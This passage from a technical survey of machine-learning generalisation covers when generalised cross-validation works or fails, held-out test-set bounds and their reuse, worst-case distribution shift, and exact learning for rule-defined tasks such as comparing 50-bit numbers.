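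Jacot and colleagues tested the estimator on 2,000 handwritten sevens and nines and on 1,000 examples from the Higgs data set. Its estimates closely followed the true error over a wide range of ridges and kernel widths. With only 200 digits, both the estimator and leave-one-out cross-validation identified the settings with the lowest test error, but a common likelihood criterion selected ridges that were too large.

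Wei and colleagues tested generalised cross-validation on tangent kernels of ResNets with up to 101 layers. More than 90% of the predictions were within 0.09 of the true error, in both absolute and relative terms. The table shows how the error changes with the number of training examples n, with the best ridge for each n. The last column is for a measure based on the length of the weight vector divided by √n, the main quantity in many classical bounds for linear models.

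| Data and network | Measured error | Generalised cross-validation | Norm-based measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, untrained ResNet-18 | n^(−0.166) | n^(−0.192) | n^(+0.121) |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-18 | n^(−0.162) | n^(−0.182) | n^(+0.044) |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained ResNet-34 | n^(−0.124) | n^(−0.124) | n^(+0.166) |
| Food-101, pretrained ResNet-101 | n^(−0.099) | n^(−0.085) | n^(+0.188) |

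The norm-based measure grows while the error falls. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same problem with bounds for deep networks, but here it occurs in a linear model, so depth cannot be the cause.

The estimate applies only to the kernel model. On CIFAR-100, the pretrained ResNet-34 had an error rate of 19.0% as a kernel model and 15.9% after ordinary fine-tuning, and no similar formula based on training data is available for the fine-tuned network.

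### When the estimate fails

The derivation assumes Gaussian universality, a test error on a single run that is close to its average, and independent training examples. If a data file contains each of the 200 examples in the least-squares problem twice, the fitted weights stay the same, so the test error is still about 2 and the training error about 0.50. But the formula now uses n = 400 and returns 0.50/(1 − 100/400)² = 0.89, which is impossible because it is below the noise variance. Leave-one-out also fails, because a copy of each omitted example stays in the training set.

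Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, analyse a milder version of the problem, common in time series, where neighbouring observations resemble each other. Generalised cross-validation gives the wrong error in this setting, and earlier corrections either overestimate or underestimate it. They derive a correction that is exact for large problems, provided the label noise has the same correlations as the inputs. They also calculate how much testing on observations soon after the training period underestimates the error of long-term forecasts.

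The accuracy of generalised cross-validation also depends on the training method. Patil, Wu and Tibshirani (2024) prove in *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* that it is wrong at almost every stopping time for least squares trained by gradient descent, even with independent Gaussian features and a truly linear target. This happens although stopping early has nearly the same effect as a ridge penalty, for which the estimator works. In their experiment with 3,000 examples and 6,000 features, the estimate was far from the true error.

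This happens because gradient descent fits some directions of the data exponentially faster than others. Late in training, almost all the remaining training error lies in the slowest direction, so the estimate depends on the labels in that direction alone and becomes far too large. A small ridge penalty leaves some error in every direction, so the estimate averages over many directions. Leave-one-out cross-validation stayed accurate throughout training, and Patil and colleagues proved this under weak assumptions. They also used the individual leave-one-out errors to construct prediction intervals.

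The estimator can also fail for an average of several models. According to *Corrected generalized cross-validation for finite ensembles of penalized estimators* (2023), it is right for an infinite ensemble of ridge models trained on random subsets of the data, but wrong for any finite ensemble, because the subsets overlap.

### The held-out test

The simplest way to find the test error is to keep some labelled examples out of training. Because the model does not depend on them, Hoeffding's inequality applies directly, without a union bound. With 10,000 unseen examples, the measured error rate is within

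√(ln(2/0.05) / 20,000) = 0.0136

of the true one with 95% confidence, or 1.4 percentage points. The calculation is the same for a linear classifier and for a network with a trillion weights. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) describes such a test-set bound as a confidence interval for a binomial distribution. Using that distribution directly gives a tighter result at low error rates. If the model gets 500 of the 10,000 examples wrong, the interval is roughly 4.6% to 5.4%.

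Few bounds computed from training data are as tight as estimates from an ordinary split into training and test data. For a description-length bound based on 50,000 training images to be within 1.4 points of the training error, the model would have to be described in about 22 bits. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) notes that the best bounds for neural networks are still much weaker than such estimates.

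Test examples cannot be used for training, which matters when there are few examples. With 100 test examples, the Hoeffding margin is 13.6 points. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) examines whether a PAC-Bayes bound, which uses all the data for both training and evaluation, can do better. In small artificial classification problems, the standard PAC-Bayes method was competitive with a simple test-set bound (the Chernoff bound) but looser than the exact binomial one.

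The guarantee from a held-out test also weakens or fails when people reuse the test. If someone tests 1,000 models fixed in advance and keeps the best, the union bound raises the margin for 10,000 examples from 1.4 to 2.3 points. If later models depend on earlier test results, this calculation no longer applies, because those models are not independent of the test data. Uniform convergence addresses the same difficulty for training data.

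In practice, reusing a test set appears to do little damage. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that models with better results on an old test set also did better on a new one, even though the newer models had more time to adapt to the old set. The paper's explanation is that the models make mostly the same mistakes, so testing a thousand of them gives far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a lucky result.

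The held-out test is therefore better than both kinds of theory for certifying a finished model when labelled data is plentiful. A bound from training data is most useful when labels are scarce or when it has to cover many models at once.

### What theory adds to a test score

A test score does not show why a model generalises well. For example, networks pretrained on ImageNet generalise better on other image tasks than untrained ones. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the pretrained kernel's leading eigenmodes, which match the target better. They also found that the kernel's eigenvalues fall more slowly, so it has more effective dimensions. This contradicts the common explanation that pretraining gives a simpler representation with fewer effective dimensions.

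For the ResNet-34 kernels on CIFAR-100, the squared target coefficients fall roughly like i^(−1.02) before pretraining and i^(−1.13) after it, where i is the index of the eigenmode. Under the average-error formula, the test error should fall like n^(−0.016) before pretraining and n^(−0.128) after it, where n is the number of training examples. The measured exponents were −0.014 and −0.124. At the measured rates, ten times as much data reduces the error by about 3% for the untrained kernel and 25% for the pretrained one.

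This is also a prediction about models that nobody has trained yet. A test score describes one model at one sample size, so it cannot show whether collecting ten times as much data would be worthwhile. It can also lead to the wrong choice of method. Of the two kernels compared earlier, the one with the lower error at 100 examples had the higher error from 172 examples onwards.

Worst-case theory can also establish limits that apply to every learning algorithm, including those not yet invented, such as the lower bound for a class of given VC dimension. Experiments cannot establish such limits, because the failure of every method tested does not rule out that an untested method would succeed.

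*Generalization in Deep Learning* conjectures that networks sometimes generalise well partly because people search for good ones with a validation set, which is held-out data used to choose between models. Its guarantee for this procedure holds however the candidates depend on the training data, provided they do not depend on the validation data. If the conjecture is right, a theory that considers only the architecture and the optimiser omits this selection step, which is part of the explanation.

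### Rare inputs and changed sources

Held-out tests, bounds and average-error formulas usually concern the mean loss on new data from the same source as the training data. A model with a small mean loss can still have a serious fault. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on 10,000 test examples. With 95% confidence, its error rate is at most 0.03%, so a service that handles ten million inputs a day could still make 3,000 errors daily. If the model always fails on one kind of input that makes up 1 in 100,000, there is a 90% chance that the test contains no such input.

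Checking how a model performs on a rare kind of input requires a separate sample of that input. If the model answers 100 such examples correctly, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on that kind is below about 3%. But someone has to know in advance which kind to collect.

The source of the data can also change after training, and the guarantee from a held-out test covers only the source that supplied the test examples. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls the split into training and test data the simple trick that machine learning depends on, and notes that there are many reasons why benchmark results may not transfer to the real world.

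One can calculate how much a change of a given size in the data distribution could increase a model's expected loss. *Generalization Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms via the Worst-Case Data-Generating Probability Measure* (Zou, Perlaza and colleagues, 2023) does this for a fixed model by finding the distribution with the largest expected loss among all those within a chosen KL divergence of a reference distribution. A solution always exists if the loss is bounded. Whenever one exists, it multiplies the reference probability of each example by a factor proportional to e^(loss/β), where the constant β depends on the permitted divergence.

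For right-or-wrong answers, this means that every input the model gets wrong becomes more common by the same factor. Suppose the error rate is 1% under the reference distribution and the permitted divergence is 0.1 nats, about the divergence from a fair coin to one that lands heads 72% of the time. The inputs the model gets wrong can then become eight times as common, which raises the error rate to 8%. This limits the damage from a change of known size, but the user has to choose what size to allow for without any information from the training data.

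The calculation by Zou and colleagues covers every change up to a given size, whereas the extension of the average-error formula to new test distributions gives the error for one particular change.

### Tasks in which every answer must be right

In arithmetic or logical deduction, a single wrong step can invalidate the result. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, argue that such tasks need a different goal, *exact learning*, which requires a model to be right on every input. They define its loss as the largest expected loss on any single input, which equals the largest expected loss under any input distribution when the correct answers stay the same.

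A PAC guarantee also holds for every distribution, but only when the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. An input too rare to appear in training is also rare in testing, so a mistake on it adds little to the model's error, whereas in exact learning the same mistake counts as complete failure.

Their main example uses strings of d bits and two linear classifiers. One always outputs 0, and the other outputs 1 only for the string of all zeros. If the training strings are uniformly random, a learner cannot tell the two apart until the all-zero string appears. Classical theory guarantees an average error below 1/d for any linear target after about d² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 bits, the error falls below 1% after about 10,000 examples, but reliably identifying the right classifier takes on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ examples, or about 10³⁰.

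Almost all the labels in this example are 0. In a second example, both rules output 1 about half the time. The string represents two 50-bit numbers, and the task is to say whether the first is at least as large as the second. The alternative rule requires the first to be strictly larger. Both rules are linear, and they differ only when the numbers are equal, which happens with probability 2⁻⁵⁰.

György and colleagues prove a limit for any two rules that disagree with probability q. With fewer than 1/(2q) examples, there is at least a 50% chance that the sample contains no input on which the rules disagree. The learner then sees the same data under both rules, so it must be wrong for one of them at least half the time. Overall, it fails with probability at least 1/4 for at least one of the rules. For the two comparison rules, this limit is about 560 trillion examples. A held-out test of 10,000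 random pairs would almost certainly give both rules a perfect score.

Exact learning can take fewer examples when the candidate rules disagree more often. For the perceptron whose weights are all +1 or −1, a number of examples proportional to d was enough for the student to match the teacher exactly.

A learner needs to fail on only one of the two comparison rules, but György and colleagues show that many standard learners cannot succeed on the one a practitioner cares about. Swapping the two numbers and reversing all the labels turns one rule into the other. A fully connected network trained by gradient descent from the usual random starting weights treats all input positions and both labels alike, so it cannot favour either rule.

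Choosing the training data can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. For any linear rule on d bits, there is a set of at most 2d + 2 examples from which a maximum-margin classifier learns the rule exactly. For 100 bits, that is 202 examples instead of trillions. But the set depends on both the rule and the learner. Whoever selects it must already know the rule, and György and colleagues expect a neural network to do poorly with the same examples.

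Changing the task can also help. One transformer was trained on logic problems with written reasoning steps, so that it learned to apply one rule at a time. Its accuracy was 1.0 on problems from the training generator and 0.999 on problems from a different one. In earlier work by other researchers, transformers trained without such steps had dropped to chance level when the generator changed. The 0.001 error rate on the different generator has a negligible effect on average accuracy, but it means the model has not learned the task exactly.

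György and colleagues consider the objection that existing methods keep improving and may eventually become exact, or close enough in practice. They reply that even unlikely mistakes are unacceptable if one could be catastrophic, and that this concern grows as people give AI systems more freedom to act. Their argument is strongest where rules define the correct answer. They accept that exactness is generally impossible in tasks such as recognising images, where only data define the answer.

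Exactness is also hard to verify. A complete test on pairs of 50-bit numbers would have 2¹⁰⁰ cases, so verification would require a proof about the network. One can instead check each answer. In systems such as AlphaProof, which searches for mathematical proofs in a formal language, a program checks every step, so a badly trained network makes the search slower but cannot produce a false proof. This works only when the problem is already in formal language. If a learned model translates it from ordinary language, the translation can be wrong. György and colleagues cite a 2025 system that translated 76% of problems correctly when they resembled its training data, and 46% when they did not.
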